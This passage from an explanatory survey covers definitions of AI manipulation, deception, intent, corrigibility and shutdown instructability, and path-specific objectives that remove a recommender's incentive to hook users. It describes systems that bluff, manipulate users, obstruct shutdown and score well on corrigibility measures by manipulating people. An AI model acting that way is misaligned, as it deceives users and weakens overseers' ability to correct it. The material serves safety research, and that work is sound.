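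The table also includes the definition from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, under "undermined reasoning". The early definition by Carroll, Chan and colleagues appears under "incentive, intent and covertness". We can apply it to the human cases by treating the person or government as the system.

| Case | Hidden influence | Trickery | Pressure | Incentive, intent and covertness | Undermined reasoning |
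|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crashes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Open guilt trip | no | if the guilt is excessive | yes | no | probably |
| Smoking warnings | no | not if the fear fits the danger | no | no | probably not |
| Organ-donation default | depends on what people can easily notice | no | no | depends on what people notice | unclear |
| Random exploration | no | depends on the wording | no | no | no |

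Checking each statement for truth is not enough, as the plane crash example shows. Everything the brother says is true, but he draws his sister's attention to rare crashes, which makes flying seem more dangerous than it is. If he intends her to believe that, he also deceives her. If he openly said "I'm scared of flying and I don't want you to go," his influence would no longer be hidden, but she might still overestimate the danger, so the trickery account could still apply.

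The guilt trip also raises a problem for how Carroll, Chan and colleagues separate manipulation from coercion. The daughter knows what her father is doing and may well resent it. They classify influence that a person is aware of but doesn't agree to as coercion. But they also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone with only one acceptable choice, and the daughter can stay at home. Her father's appeal therefore fits neither category, and the pressure account was designed for such cases.

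Smoking warnings are a standard counterexample to the loose version of the view that manipulation bypasses reason. They work through fear and may give the smoker no new information, but many people don't regard them as manipulative. The trickery account can explain this, because fear is an appropriate response to a real danger. A safeguard that blocked every appeal to emotion would also stop a chatbot from telling a user what it is like to have a lung disease.

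The organ-donation default is a "nudge", meaning it influences people by changing how they encounter a choice, without removing any option. Susser and colleagues consider some nudges manipulative, depending on what people could easily find out. The DeepMind study lists nudging separately from manipulation, which suggests that the default isn't manipulation. But the study also describes exploiting mental shortcuts and biases as a way to manipulate people, and defaults work partly because people tend to leave things as they are.

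Defenders of nudges argue that someone has to choose a default, so choosing one deliberately can't be manipulative. Noggle responds with an analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A man taking a crowded train to a job interview can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but this doesn't entitle him to push a rival candidate out just before the doors close.

The random recommendation also satisfies three of the four axes. The system is rewarded for hooking the user, the user doesn't know about it, and we can assume that it harms them. Carroll, Chan and colleagues think a definition that counted it as manipulation would be somewhat too lax, because the system behaved this way only by accident. Under Klenk's view, it might count, since a random choice doesn't depend on the user's reasons. Because the user is hooked either way, a designer may want a safeguard to prevent more than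 manipulation, for instance by forbidding the hooked state whatever caused it.

### What an enforcer would have to observe

The DeepMind study distinguishes two harms of manipulation. Manipulation always involves "process harm", because it undermines a person's ability to reason. It causes "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is against the person's interests. The researchers measured process harm by counting manipulative cues in the model's messages, and outcome harm by comparing changes in participants' beliefs and behaviour with changes in people who only read information cards.

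They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because legitimate arguments and manipulative cues can both change people's minds. Neither measure directly tests whether anyone's reasoning got worse. One participant could recognise a manipulative cue and ignore it, and another could change her mind because of a good argument in the same conversation.

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) treat hidden aims, exploitation of a person's weaknesses and tailoring to the individual as signs of manipulation, though not all three have to be present. They judge separately whether the influence is good or bad, so their framework also covers hidden aims that benefit the user, which a definition based on harm would leave out. In one of their examples, a lonely user says they have no one to talk to, and a chatbot with a hidden aim of increasing dependence might offer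 to be the one place the user can always turn to.

Shen and colleagues tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation predict how much people change their minds. 1,035 participants in the United States and Britain chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with GPT-4o. Depending on the condition, the model had a harmful hidden aim, a beneficial one or none, and it either adapted its replies to the participant's profile or didn't. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Scores from four existing frameworks for automatically detecting manipulation or persuasion did not correlate with how far these ratings moved. When language models had to predict the movement directly, their predictions correlated moderately with it, at about 0.3 to 0.5.

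This means an enforcer can't use a score for manipulative language as a substitute for measuring the effect on people, or the other way round. The detectors may still have been right about manipulation. If manipulation depends on the method used, a failed attempt still counts, and a large change of mind may come from good advice.

The definitions require quite different evidence:

| Definition | What an enforcer would have to observe |
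|---|---|
| Hidden influence | What the person knew about the influence and could easily have found out |
| Trickery | Whether the resulting beliefs are true and the emotions appropriate; on one version, also what the system took to be true |
| Pressure | What it costs the person to refuse |
| Incentive, intent and covertness | How the reward depends on the person, how the system behaves across many situations, and what the person knows |
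| Undermined reasoning | How the influence affected the person's reasoning, or cues that reliably indicate this |
| Hidden aims, weaknesses and tailoring | The system's instructions and training objective, the person's weaknesses, and how the replies respond to them |

A developer can inspect the instructions and the reward before anyone uses the system. Conversation records show threats and false statements, but usually not whether a user understood what the system was doing. One manipulative reply could be an accident, so intent is difficult to establish from a single conversation, but the developer can rerun the system with different users and circumstances to see whether the behaviour follows the reward. A runtime filter has less evidence because it must judge a reply before the person reads it, and can only predict what the person will notice and how they will reason.

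## Formal definitions proposed so far

Most formal definitions cover either one component of manipulation, such as intent or deception, or one thing manipulation can damage, such as a person's control over an AI system. They are narrower than the philosophical accounts but precise enough to use in calculations, including for the recommender with two kinds of item.

### Intent as the reason for a policy

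*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases its definition of intention on whether an agent would still act if the outcome were guaranteed anyway. For example, someone who waters her plants intends them to grow if their growth is her reason for watering them, so she wouldn't bother if they were guaranteed to grow without it.

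Let a be the action an agent takes, and let REF(a) be a "reference set" of other actions to compare it with. The agent intends to affect a variable O by doing a if O belongs to some set of variables O′ for which

E[u(a)] ≤ max over a′ in REF(a) of E[u(a′), with O′ as under a],

and no smaller part of O′ has this property. The left side is the expected utility of a. On the right, the agent does something else, but the variables in O′ still take the values that a would have given them. If some alternative is then at least as good, the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a.

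The definition uses a set of variables because an agent can have several reasons for one action. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are about to have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. He would lose his reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed, so he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, guaranteeing Rufus's death would remove his reason, and Sibella's death would be an unintended side effect.

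We can apply this to the recommender that shows bait for five steps and earns 8.5. A policy that recommends one useful item and then switches to bait normally earns 1 + 0.5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7.5, but it would earn 1 + 4 × 2 = 9 if the user were certain to be hooked after the first step anyway. Starting with bait would then be pointless, so the recommender intends to hook the user.

The definition of an instrumental control incentive does the opposite, keeping the system's decision fixed and changing the user's state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* nevertheless proves that the same path test applies to a closely related definition of intent.

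Whether the recommender counts as intending to hook the user can depend on the reference set. Suppose we compare the bait policy only with the most obviously harmless alternative, recommending useful items throughout. A useful item is worth 1 in both states, so this alternative earns 5 even if the user is certain to be hooked. That is less than 8.5, so guaranteeing the hooked state doesn't remove the reason for choosing bait, and the definition misses the recommender's intent to hook the user.

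Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss this sensitivity with a rescue case. An agent can save Tom and Jim, which would ruin his new shoes, or save only George, or do nothing. If he saves George, he intends only to save George when his choice is compared with doing nothing, but he also intends to keep his shoes dry when it is compared with saving Tom and Jim. They suggest including both the default action and what society regards as the moral choice among the alternatives, and accept that people may disagree about the right model.

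Whether an agent counts as intending an outcome also depends on which variables the model includes. In a version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless the agent diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. The agent intends the man's death if the model has a variable only for the death, but if the model also has a separate variable for the trolley hitting him, the agent intends only the hit. Similarly, if a model of a news feed had separate variables for users clicking more on articles from their own side and for users distrusting the other side, the feed would count as intending only the clicks, even if the two always occur together.

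Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also say that an agent intends a variable to take a particular value if, roughly, that is the best value the agent considers possible. *The Reasons that Agents Act* shows that this definition fails for a recommender that maximises watch time. The recommender gets its highest reward when the user falls asleep with the app running, which it can't cause. The definition therefore implies that the recommender intends the user to watch only in this case, even though it can influence the others.

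The newer definition therefore looks at outcomes in particular "settings", meaning particular values of all the random factors in the model. A system with policy π intends the outcomes Y in the settings W if some alternative policy π̂ satisfies

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y held at its values under π in the settings W],

and no smaller Y or W would do. When the user is asleep, she watches whatever the system does, so those settings drop out of W. An agent can then intend only what it believes it can cause.

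Intent in this sense covers far more than manipulation. The tutor, for example, intends the student to learn fractions. The watch-time recommender has two equally effective policies, one that matches the user's taste in comedy or drama and one that shows her addictive content, and under both it intends to make her watch. A definition of manipulation therefore needs another condition to separate bad strategies from good ones.

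### Side effects and frozen habits

Hal Ashton draws on criminal law in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021). Under his definition, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause it, and aims at it. The aim may be explicit or implicit. An implicit aim requires only that another available action was foreseeably less likely to have that result.

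The implicit version covers a recommender that could have avoided getting its user addicted, even if nobody knows the recommender's reward. Taken literally, it also covers a chatbot that truthfully explains a serious diagnosis, since saying nothing would have been less likely to upset the patient. Ashton defends the clause as a description of what courts do when they can't directly observe what the accused was thinking. He adds that an algorithm using the clause to avoid bad outcomes would have to balance this against its task, because otherwise a very safe autonomous vehicle might never leave the garage.

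The law also recognises "oblique intent", which covers side effects that were extremely likely. Someone who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it obliquely intends to kill the passengers. If bait makes users anxious and the recommender's model predicts this with near certainty, oblique intent covers the anxiety, which the other definitions treat as an unintended side effect. *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) translates the idea into causal models in a form that doesn't require knowing the actor's utility function. But the actor still has to foresee the effect, so a designer could avoid a finding of intent by giving the system no way to represent anxiety. Courts have sometimes treated people who deliberately avoid knowing something as if they knew it.

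Ashton's requirements exclude the recommender that shows bait once while choosing at random. While an algorithm is still exploring, it acts to find out what its actions do, so it is hard to say that it intends the results.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes a behavioural test of intention for systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect. Under this test, a system intended an outcome if it changes its policy when that outcome is guaranteed. In one trial, a user told GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 urged them to call an ambulance and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, so by this test it had intended the user to get an ambulance.

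The test can also identify the wrong intention. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence made the subject of the text more obvious.

The behavioural test matches the definition based on beliefs only for a system that always adapts optimally. One agent was trained on a video game in which the coin always lay at the end of the level. When researchers put the coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end. It had not intended to get the coin. A chatbot that learned to flatter users for good ratings might likewise keep flattering someone whose good rating is guaranteed. The test would then show no intent to get the rating, although the ratings produced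 the flattery.

### Deception in the attack-or-retreat game

Deception requires a false belief as well as intent. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a definition that Ward and others developed for structural causal games, which are causal influence diagrams with more than one agent. The definition concerns a signaller S, a target T and a proposition φ.

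T believes φ if T acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would act differently after observing that φ is false. Writing D^T for T's decision, this means

D^T = D^T(φ observed true) ≠ D^T(φ observed false).

S deceives T about φ if S intentionally causes D^T, T believes φ although it is false, and S doesn't believe φ.

In their first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for not being attacked, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

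The target's best response is to attack only a signaller that retreats. This gives the signaller the following payoffs.

| Signaller's policy | If strong | If weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| The same honest policy, if the target never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Bluffing beats honesty by 0.1. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would be better, so the signaller bluffs in order to prevent an attack, which satisfies the condition on intent. When the signaller is weak, the target doesn't attack. It would have done the same after observing a strong signaller, and would have attacked after observing a weak one, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller doesn't share this belief, because it defends regardless of its strength and therefore doesn't act on the proposition that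 it is strong. All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target.

However, the target's estimate of the odds is accurate. It knows that nine out of ten signallers are strong, and because strong and weak signallers alike defend, seeing one defend gives it no new information. It would also have held back without any signal. The definition treats a sensible bet that occasionally loses as a false belief. The bluff harms the target only compared with the honest policy, which would have revealed the weak signallers.

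Sahbane and colleagues trained signallers by reinforcement learning while keeping the target's policy fixed. Without a safeguard, the signallers learned to bluff. They tried two remedies. The first removed the link from the signaller's decision to the target's decision during training, so the signaller could gain nothing by influencing the target. The second, a "shield", checked each improved policy against the definition of deception and rejected those that met it. Both remedies produced the best honest policy.

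In their second game, the remedies lead to different results. The signaller sees a number from 0 to 2, and the target guesses it from the signaller's message. Usually the signaller gains when the guess is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. The shielded signaller learned to report the number honestly. The signaller trained without the link learned nothing, because it could only gain by influencing the target.

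The shield checks every possible setting of the game, which is feasible with a few settings but probably not with real conversations. It also needs a safe policy to start from. Sahbane and colleagues present the experiments as a proof of concept in two very simple games.

### Why true statements escape

The definition requires a false belief, so it misses manipulation that works without one. In the plane crash example, if the model contains only the proposition that the crashes happened, the sister's belief is true, so under this definition her brother hasn't deceived her.

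A modeller could add the proposition "flying is more dangerous than driving". If the sister cancels her flight but would have flown had she known the proposition was false, then by the definition she believes it. If her brother knows it is false, he has deceived her. The definition can therefore cover some statements that are true but misleading, but only if the modeller anticipates the false conclusion and includes it in the model. Nobody can list all such conclusions for a chatbot that can talk about anything.

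In other cases, such as the father's guilt trip or the friends' accurate articles about calories, there is no false conclusion to add. A hooked user may know exactly how much time she spends on the app and still be unable to stop.

Later work on deception disagrees more about the intent condition than about the false-belief condition. *AI Deception* (2025) drops intent and counts a signal as deceptive if it systematically produces beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. The belief must conflict with the signaller's own, but it may be true. On this view, a seller who thinks a pill is useless but claims that it works deceives the customer even if the pill does work, which the causal game definition would not count as deception.

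*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that definitions based on effects are too coarse to explain why a language model said something. One model may repeat a common misconception because its training text made that continuation likely, while another may choose the same false sentence because it will mislead the reader. Definitions based on effects treat these cases alike. They are useful for classifying risks, but a developer trying to remove the behaviour needs to know which cause produced it.

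Determining whether a model is deceiving someone requires attributing beliefs to it, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) identifies as a central obstacle. The paper takes the pragmatic view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps us predict its behaviour. Even so, it is often unclear whether a language model is deceiving someone strategically, reacting by reflex or playing a role.

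### Boundaries and infiltration

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch treats a person as a living system with a boundary and measures how much of the outside world gets in without passing through the proper channels. His proposal does not require intent or falsehood.

Critch divides the state of the world at time t into four parts. V_t is the person's interior, which he calls the viscera. P_t is the passive boundary, through which the world affects the person, as in perception. A_t is the active boundary, through which the person acts on the world. E_t is everything else. Infiltration at one time step is

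I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t).

I stands for mutual information, which measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The formula measures how much the environment reveals about the person's next inner state and actions, once we already know their present state and what is reaching their senses. Critch combines the time steps by taking an average or a maximum. Outward influence that bypasses the person's actions, such as mind-reading, is "exfiltration".

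*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, a post that explains Critch's idea, defines a violation as infiltration across a human boundary. The definition seems promising for describing mind control, but it gives a surprising result for ordinary text. Suppose a chatbot shows a user one of two equally likely messages, and she believes whichever she reads. The message completely determines her later belief, so the message and the belief share one bit of information.

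We can calculate the infiltration by following the message in small steps. It appears on the screen (part of E), then reaches the user's eyes (part of P), and only then changes her mind (part of V). Once we know what her eyes are receiving, the screen gives us no more information about what she will think. Infiltration is therefore zero at every step, whether the message is a proof, a lie or a threat.

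The result depends on the length of the steps. Critch mentions that this length could vary but doesn't consider it crucial, although it is for messages. If each step lasts a day, a message that is unread this morning affects what the user thinks tomorrow, and nothing reaching her senses this morning reveals it, so the infiltration is now one bit. The same would be true of a helpful letter from her doctor, so longer steps make nearly all communication a violation.

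The result also depends on where the boundary lies. A subliminal image reaches the retina, so it isn't infiltration if P includes everything that reaches the eyes, but it is if P includes only what the person consciously notices. The second choice would bring Critch's measure closer to the account of manipulation as hidden influence, though it still wouldn't cover a visible message whose purpose the reader doesn't understand.

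Another of Critch's ideas might distinguish counsel from manipulation. He describes a person by a decision rule, which predicts their next inner state and actions from their current inner state and what they sense. When two paramecia exchange DNA, they cross each other's boundaries, but neither violates the other if each opens up by following its own decision rule. A patient who agrees to an operation under anaesthetic is in a similar position.

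However, the rule only has to predict what the person does, and a gullible person can be very predictable. If someone reliably gives in to flattery, giving in is part of their decision rule, so flattering them is fully consistent with the rule. A commenter on the explanatory post makes the related objection that knowing an attacker can hijack you only through your normal inputs doesn't help much. The commenter adds that people don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out such weaknesses, so the only safe response to a superintelligent environment might be to take in no information for a long time.

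### The dispute over Markov blankets

Critch calls a boundary an "approximate directed Markov blanket". A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that once we know the blanket, we learn nothing more about the outside by observing the inside. The separation is only approximate for people because, for example, a virus can affect someone in ways they can't control.

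The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected that such a blanket can't follow anything that moves in response to its surroundings. In a model with one variable for each place at each moment, a grasshopper may jump left or right depending on what it sees, so no fixed set of these variables always contains the grasshopper and nothing else. A model that already has a variable for the grasshopper avoids this problem, but then the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

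Defenders replied that a blanket can consist of quantities that move with the animal, such as its skin temperature or the light reaching its eyes, rather than fixed places. According to *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, Demski no longer endorses his argument. However, an AI system would still have to identify these moving quantities, and Critch's measure also requires distinguishing inward influences from outward ones.

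Settling the dispute over how to define the blanket would help a system identify the people whose boundaries it should respect, but it wouldn't change whether manipulative text counts as a violation, because text enters through the senses under any definition.

### How much a person can still change the system

Other definitions concern what the person can still do to the AI system. An AI system is "corrigible" if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. The best-known informal definition, by Soares and colleagues in 2015, includes the requirement that the system not try to manipulate or deceive them.

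Policy-modification corrigibility turns part of this into a number. It compares the human's policy now, π^H_t, with the AI system's policy at a later time n:

max over p of I(π^H_t ; π^AI_n | s_t, π^AI_t).

The measure is the number of bits of the system's later policy that the human can determine, given the present state s_t and the system's present policy. Here p is a probability distribution over the policies the human could follow. A human who can install any one of four policies scores two bits, or zero if the system disables the controls first.

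The measure is also zero if the system persuades every kind of person to install the same policy, so it detects a system that completely overrides the instructions people want to give. It can fail when only some people are susceptible. In an invented example, four kinds of people want to install policy A or B, and the system either helps them or urges everyone to install C.

| Human policy | Result with a helpful system | Result with a manipulative system |
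|---|---|---|
| Wants A, easily swayed | A | C |
| Wants B, easily swayed | B | C |
| Wants A, hard to sway | A | A |
| Wants B, hard to sway | B | B |

With the helpful system, the human can bring about two different policies, which gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With the manipulative system there are three, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, so manipulating the susceptible half improves the score. This is possible because the maximum in the formula measures the variety of results that some human could produce, regardless of what the actual human wanted. A system that did the opposite of every instruction would also get the highest possible score.

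### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) focus on one instruction, the request to shut down. Their example is a chatbot that maximises the time a person spends with it. It might shape the conversation so that the person never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window when they do.

They write H = 0 if the human requests shutdown, S = 0 if the system shuts down, and U for the human's utility, with zero as a neutral level. A policy π is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

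- Obedience: P^π(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the human requests shutdown, the system shuts down with certainty.
- Vigilance: whenever E^π[U | pa^H] < E^π[U_{S=0} | pa^H], H = 0. Here pa^H is the information available to the human. If, given that information, shutdown would be better than continuing, the human requests it. The system has to ensure this with probability 1.
- Caution: E^π[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down doesn't leave the human below the neutral level.

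Together these guarantee that the system doesn't harm the human on average. Wherever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human requests shutdown and the system obeys, so the policy as a whole is at least as good as always shutting down. Caution requires that always shutting down have an expected value of at least zero. Without caution, the system could make itself so indispensable that nobody would want to turn it off.

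The vigilance condition catches a system that uses lies, threats or missing information to prevent a shutdown that the human needs. The related property of "shutdown alignment" does not, because it requires only that the system shuts down when it should. A chatbot can satisfy it by manipulating the user and then doing the opposite of what she asks, provided this happens to match her values. In Carey and Everitt's example, the user comes to care only about being obeyed, and the chatbot gives her a utility of −1, when shutting down would have given her 0.

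They also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to "non-obstruction", an idea from Turner. A non-obstructive system leaves the human at least as well off as shutdown would, even if the human's values and behaviour had been different. The equivalence holds only for changes in values and behaviour that leave the human vigilant.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a shutdown instructable system can still influence the human's mood, preferences and instructions about anything other than shutdown. For example, it might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. If the cure is worth 10 and the manipulation subtracts 3, continuing is worth 7 and shutdown is worth 0, so a vigilant human has no need to stop the system and all three conditions can hold. The system may even manipulate people into being vigilant, for instance by frightening them.

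Whether the definition detects a change in what the human wants depends on what U measures. Suppose a user wants one hour of conversation a day, and the chatbot gradually leads her to want five. If U reflects her original wishes and the extra hours make continuing worse than shutdown, her failure to request shutdown violates vigilance. If U reflects her new wishes, she is getting what she wants, so there is no violation.

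Truthful information doesn't guarantee that an overseer will be vigilant either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a proof about a system that waits for permission, keeps its off-switch working and sends truthful messages. If its overseer approves everything without checking, the system meets every condition on its own conduct but still carries out an action worth −2, when switching it off would have been worth −1.

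Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to their three conditions. It returns a shutdown instructable policy whenever one exists, but checking vigilance and caution requires knowing U. As they point out, a designer who knew U could build a system that maximises it, and people want a way to correct AI systems largely because designers may get U wrong. They suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan in front of the human, or penalising actions with large or irreversible effects. How close these approximations come to the required certainty is an open question.

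## Training a system to ignore its effect on the user

Carey and Everitt's algorithm requires a measure of how good each outcome is for the user, which is especially hard to specify for the user's own beliefs and preferences. An earlier proposal by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt avoids this problem by not counting reward that the system gains by changing protected parts of the user's state. This removes the incentive to change those parts, though the system may still change them as a side effect.

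### Delicate and robust state

The proposal splits the state of the world into a robust part S and a delicate part Z. A video recommender's bandwidth use can belong to S, because the designer knows what it costs. A person's political beliefs belong to Z.

A state is delicate if it is both "subtle" and "manipulable". A state is subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no acceptable ranking of political views, or the designers may have a ranking but be unable to describe it. The law may forbid the reward, for example if a trading system would profit by pushing up the price of an asset. A designer may want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences. Sometimes a reward can't be enforced, because a system that rewrites its own reward function may no longer be punished for doing so.

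A variable Z, such as a user's opinions, is manipulable if deliberate actions to change it can easily cause harm. Leaving Z out of the reward function doesn't prevent this, because Z can still affect variables that the function includes. For example, a user's opinions affect what they click on.

Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. A website that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files protects the files against accidents but not against an intruder. Farquhar and his colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides. Nobody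 has a general way to prove that a state is stable, though a single harmful accident can show that it isn't.

### How the path-specific objective works

A path-specific objective counts only those effects of an action on reward that do not pass through the delicate state. To compute it, the designer chooses a default action ā and works out what course the delicate state would take after it. Each action a that the system could take at time t then gets the score

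E[U, with A_t = a, later actions chosen by π, and Z as under ā].

Here U is the total reward and π is the policy the system currently expects to follow later. The action has its real effect on the robust state, while the delicate state follows the default course whatever the system does.

In a causal influence diagram, this means deleting the arrows from the system's actions and from the robust state to later delicate states. If the arrows from the robust state stayed, a news feed could change a user's opinions by keeping her online longer. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the system can still consider her opinions when choosing an article.

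Removing these arrows leaves no directed path from the decision to any later delicate state, so the path test rules out a control incentive. Apart from a constant, the score equals the ordinary expected reward in the reduced diagram. A system that maximises the score therefore behaves in the way that would be optimal if it couldn't affect the delicate state.

In the recommender with two kinds of item, the delicate state is whether the user is balanced or hooked. If the default is a useful item, the user stays balanced under the default. A useful item then scores 1 at every step and bait scores 0.5, so over five steps useful items total 5 and bait totals 2.5. The system therefore recommends useful items however many steps there are, whereas the penalty of 4 for hooking the user was enough for five steps but not for ten.

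The objective does not reward the system for changing the user or for keeping her as she is. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, stress the difference between having no incentive to change someone's preferences and having an incentive to preserve them. A system with an incentive to preserve the user's preferences would gain by shielding her from a friend's good argument, whereas a system with no incentive either way would leave the friend alone.

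### Estimating the default course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest three ways to estimate how the delicate state would develop.

| Method | Assumed course of the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What would happen under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the system and the user |
| State baseline | What a rule about its usual development predicts | Knowledge of how the state usually develops |
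| Fixed state | It keeps its present value | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled option and the other two useful shortcuts. The estimate must not depend, even indirectly, on the action it helps to score, because this would restore the incentive. If the designer let the delicate state follow its real course under the system's actions, the objective would be ordinary reward again.

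A poor default can also lead to a poor plan. Suppose the default policy always recommends bait, and the system fixes its plan for all five steps at the start. Under the default, the user would be hooked from the second step on, so the best-scoring plan is one useful item followed by four bait items. This plan scores 9 but actually earns only 7.5. The choice of default is therefore partly a value judgement.

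Even with a good default, experiments usually can't measure the score of an action whose effects last longer than one step. For a single step, the designer can observe the robust state in users who got the candidate action and the delicate state in users who got the default, and combine the two. But over several steps, the robust state affects later delicate states, so computing the score requires knowing how the same user would have reacted to both actions.

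In an invented example, a news app opens with either a candidate article or a default article. Each article keeps half of the users who see it, and everyone who stays adopts a certain opinion. A user later clicks only if she stayed and holds that opinion. To score the candidate, the designer has to find the share of users who would stay after seeing it and would also have stayed, and so adopted the opinion, after seeing the default. The score is 0.5 if both articles would keep the same users, and 0 if the candidate would keep only those the default would lose. An experiment cannot determine which score is right, because each user sees only one article and the data are the same in both cases.

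Farquhar, Carey and Everitt rely on a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl to show when the effect that the objective counts is hard to calculate. The difficulty comes from variables like "stays on the app", which affect the reward along one path that the objective counts and another that it ignores. In a simulation, the designer can still calculate the counted effect by replaying the same chance events with each article. With real people, the designer has to add assumptions that no experiment can fully check. If the resulting estimate is wrong, the system may choose its actions badly, but it still has no incentive to change the user as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action.

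### The ice cream and the river

The first experiment with the method is a small planning problem. An agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
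| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Push | Reward 0, and the person falls into the river | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. In a case this simple, a designer could subtract 11 points for pushing, which would reduce the total to −1 and make the long path better. The path-specific objective prevents the push without a penalty by fixing the person's position at "on the path". Pushing then doesn't open the short path, so the agent takes the long one and earns 1.

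Farquhar, Carey and Everitt then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes pushed the person by accident and then deliberately took the short path. It earned 1.43 on average, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for pushing. They consider this flexibility desirable in many cases, since an agent that never used the short path would score lower even with the penalty. But the objective gives the agent no reason to help the person out of the water.

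The same flexibility looks worse in a recommender. Suppose useful items now also hook a balanced user, with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The system still prefers useful items for balanced users, because they score 1 and bait scores 0.5. Once a user is hooked, the system serves bait, because with the user's present state fixed at "hooked", bait scores 2 and a useful item scores 1. About 34% of users are already receiving bait at the fifth step, and only 59% (0.9⁵) are still balanced after it. The system never had an incentive to hook any of them, but the user state was not stable.

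The designer could fix the user's state at its initial value instead of its present one. The system would then keep recommending useful items to hooked users, but it would also ignore changes that users make for their own reasons. It would still hook 41% of users within five steps.

Real content could have side effects of this kind. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe a user who would be radicalised by the articles he finds most interesting. A recommender that simply looks for interesting articles will radicalise him without gaining anything from the change in his beliefs. They leave such side effects to future research.

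### Incentives that training can reveal

The recommender needs several steps to profit from a hooked user, so training it only on immediate reward could be a simpler solution. Krueger and colleagues found that whether this works depends on the whole training procedure. They call an incentive "hidden" if the system behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if the system would learn to act on it with enough capacity and training.

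In one of their tests, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step, so it resembles showing bait to a balanced user. A learner that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect. This is the intended behaviour in the test, because a learner that cooperates is giving up immediate reward to improve its future situation.

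Ordinary learners trained on immediate reward passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the learners often cooperated, even though each still learned only from its immediate reward. A learner that has been cooperating tends to be in a better position when selection happens, so selection can favour a habit that its own training would discourage. A company might reveal the same incentive without noticing, for example by training several short-sighted recommenders and keeping the one with the highest engagement after a month.

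Even without selection, Q-learning with no weight on future rewards learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. A learner that mostly repeats its last move usually sees cooperation rewarded with 0 and defection with −0.5, so cooperation can seem as good as defection. These failures occurred only when the initial state was cooperation and the learner was given one artificial memory of defecting. Without this setup, the learner always came to defect.

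The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes a sacrifice to improve the next state, another learner benefits. Swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary learners, and no Q-learning run with swapping ended up mostly cooperating. Swapping worked less well with a population of only ten and selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

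### Preference drift in a simulated recommender

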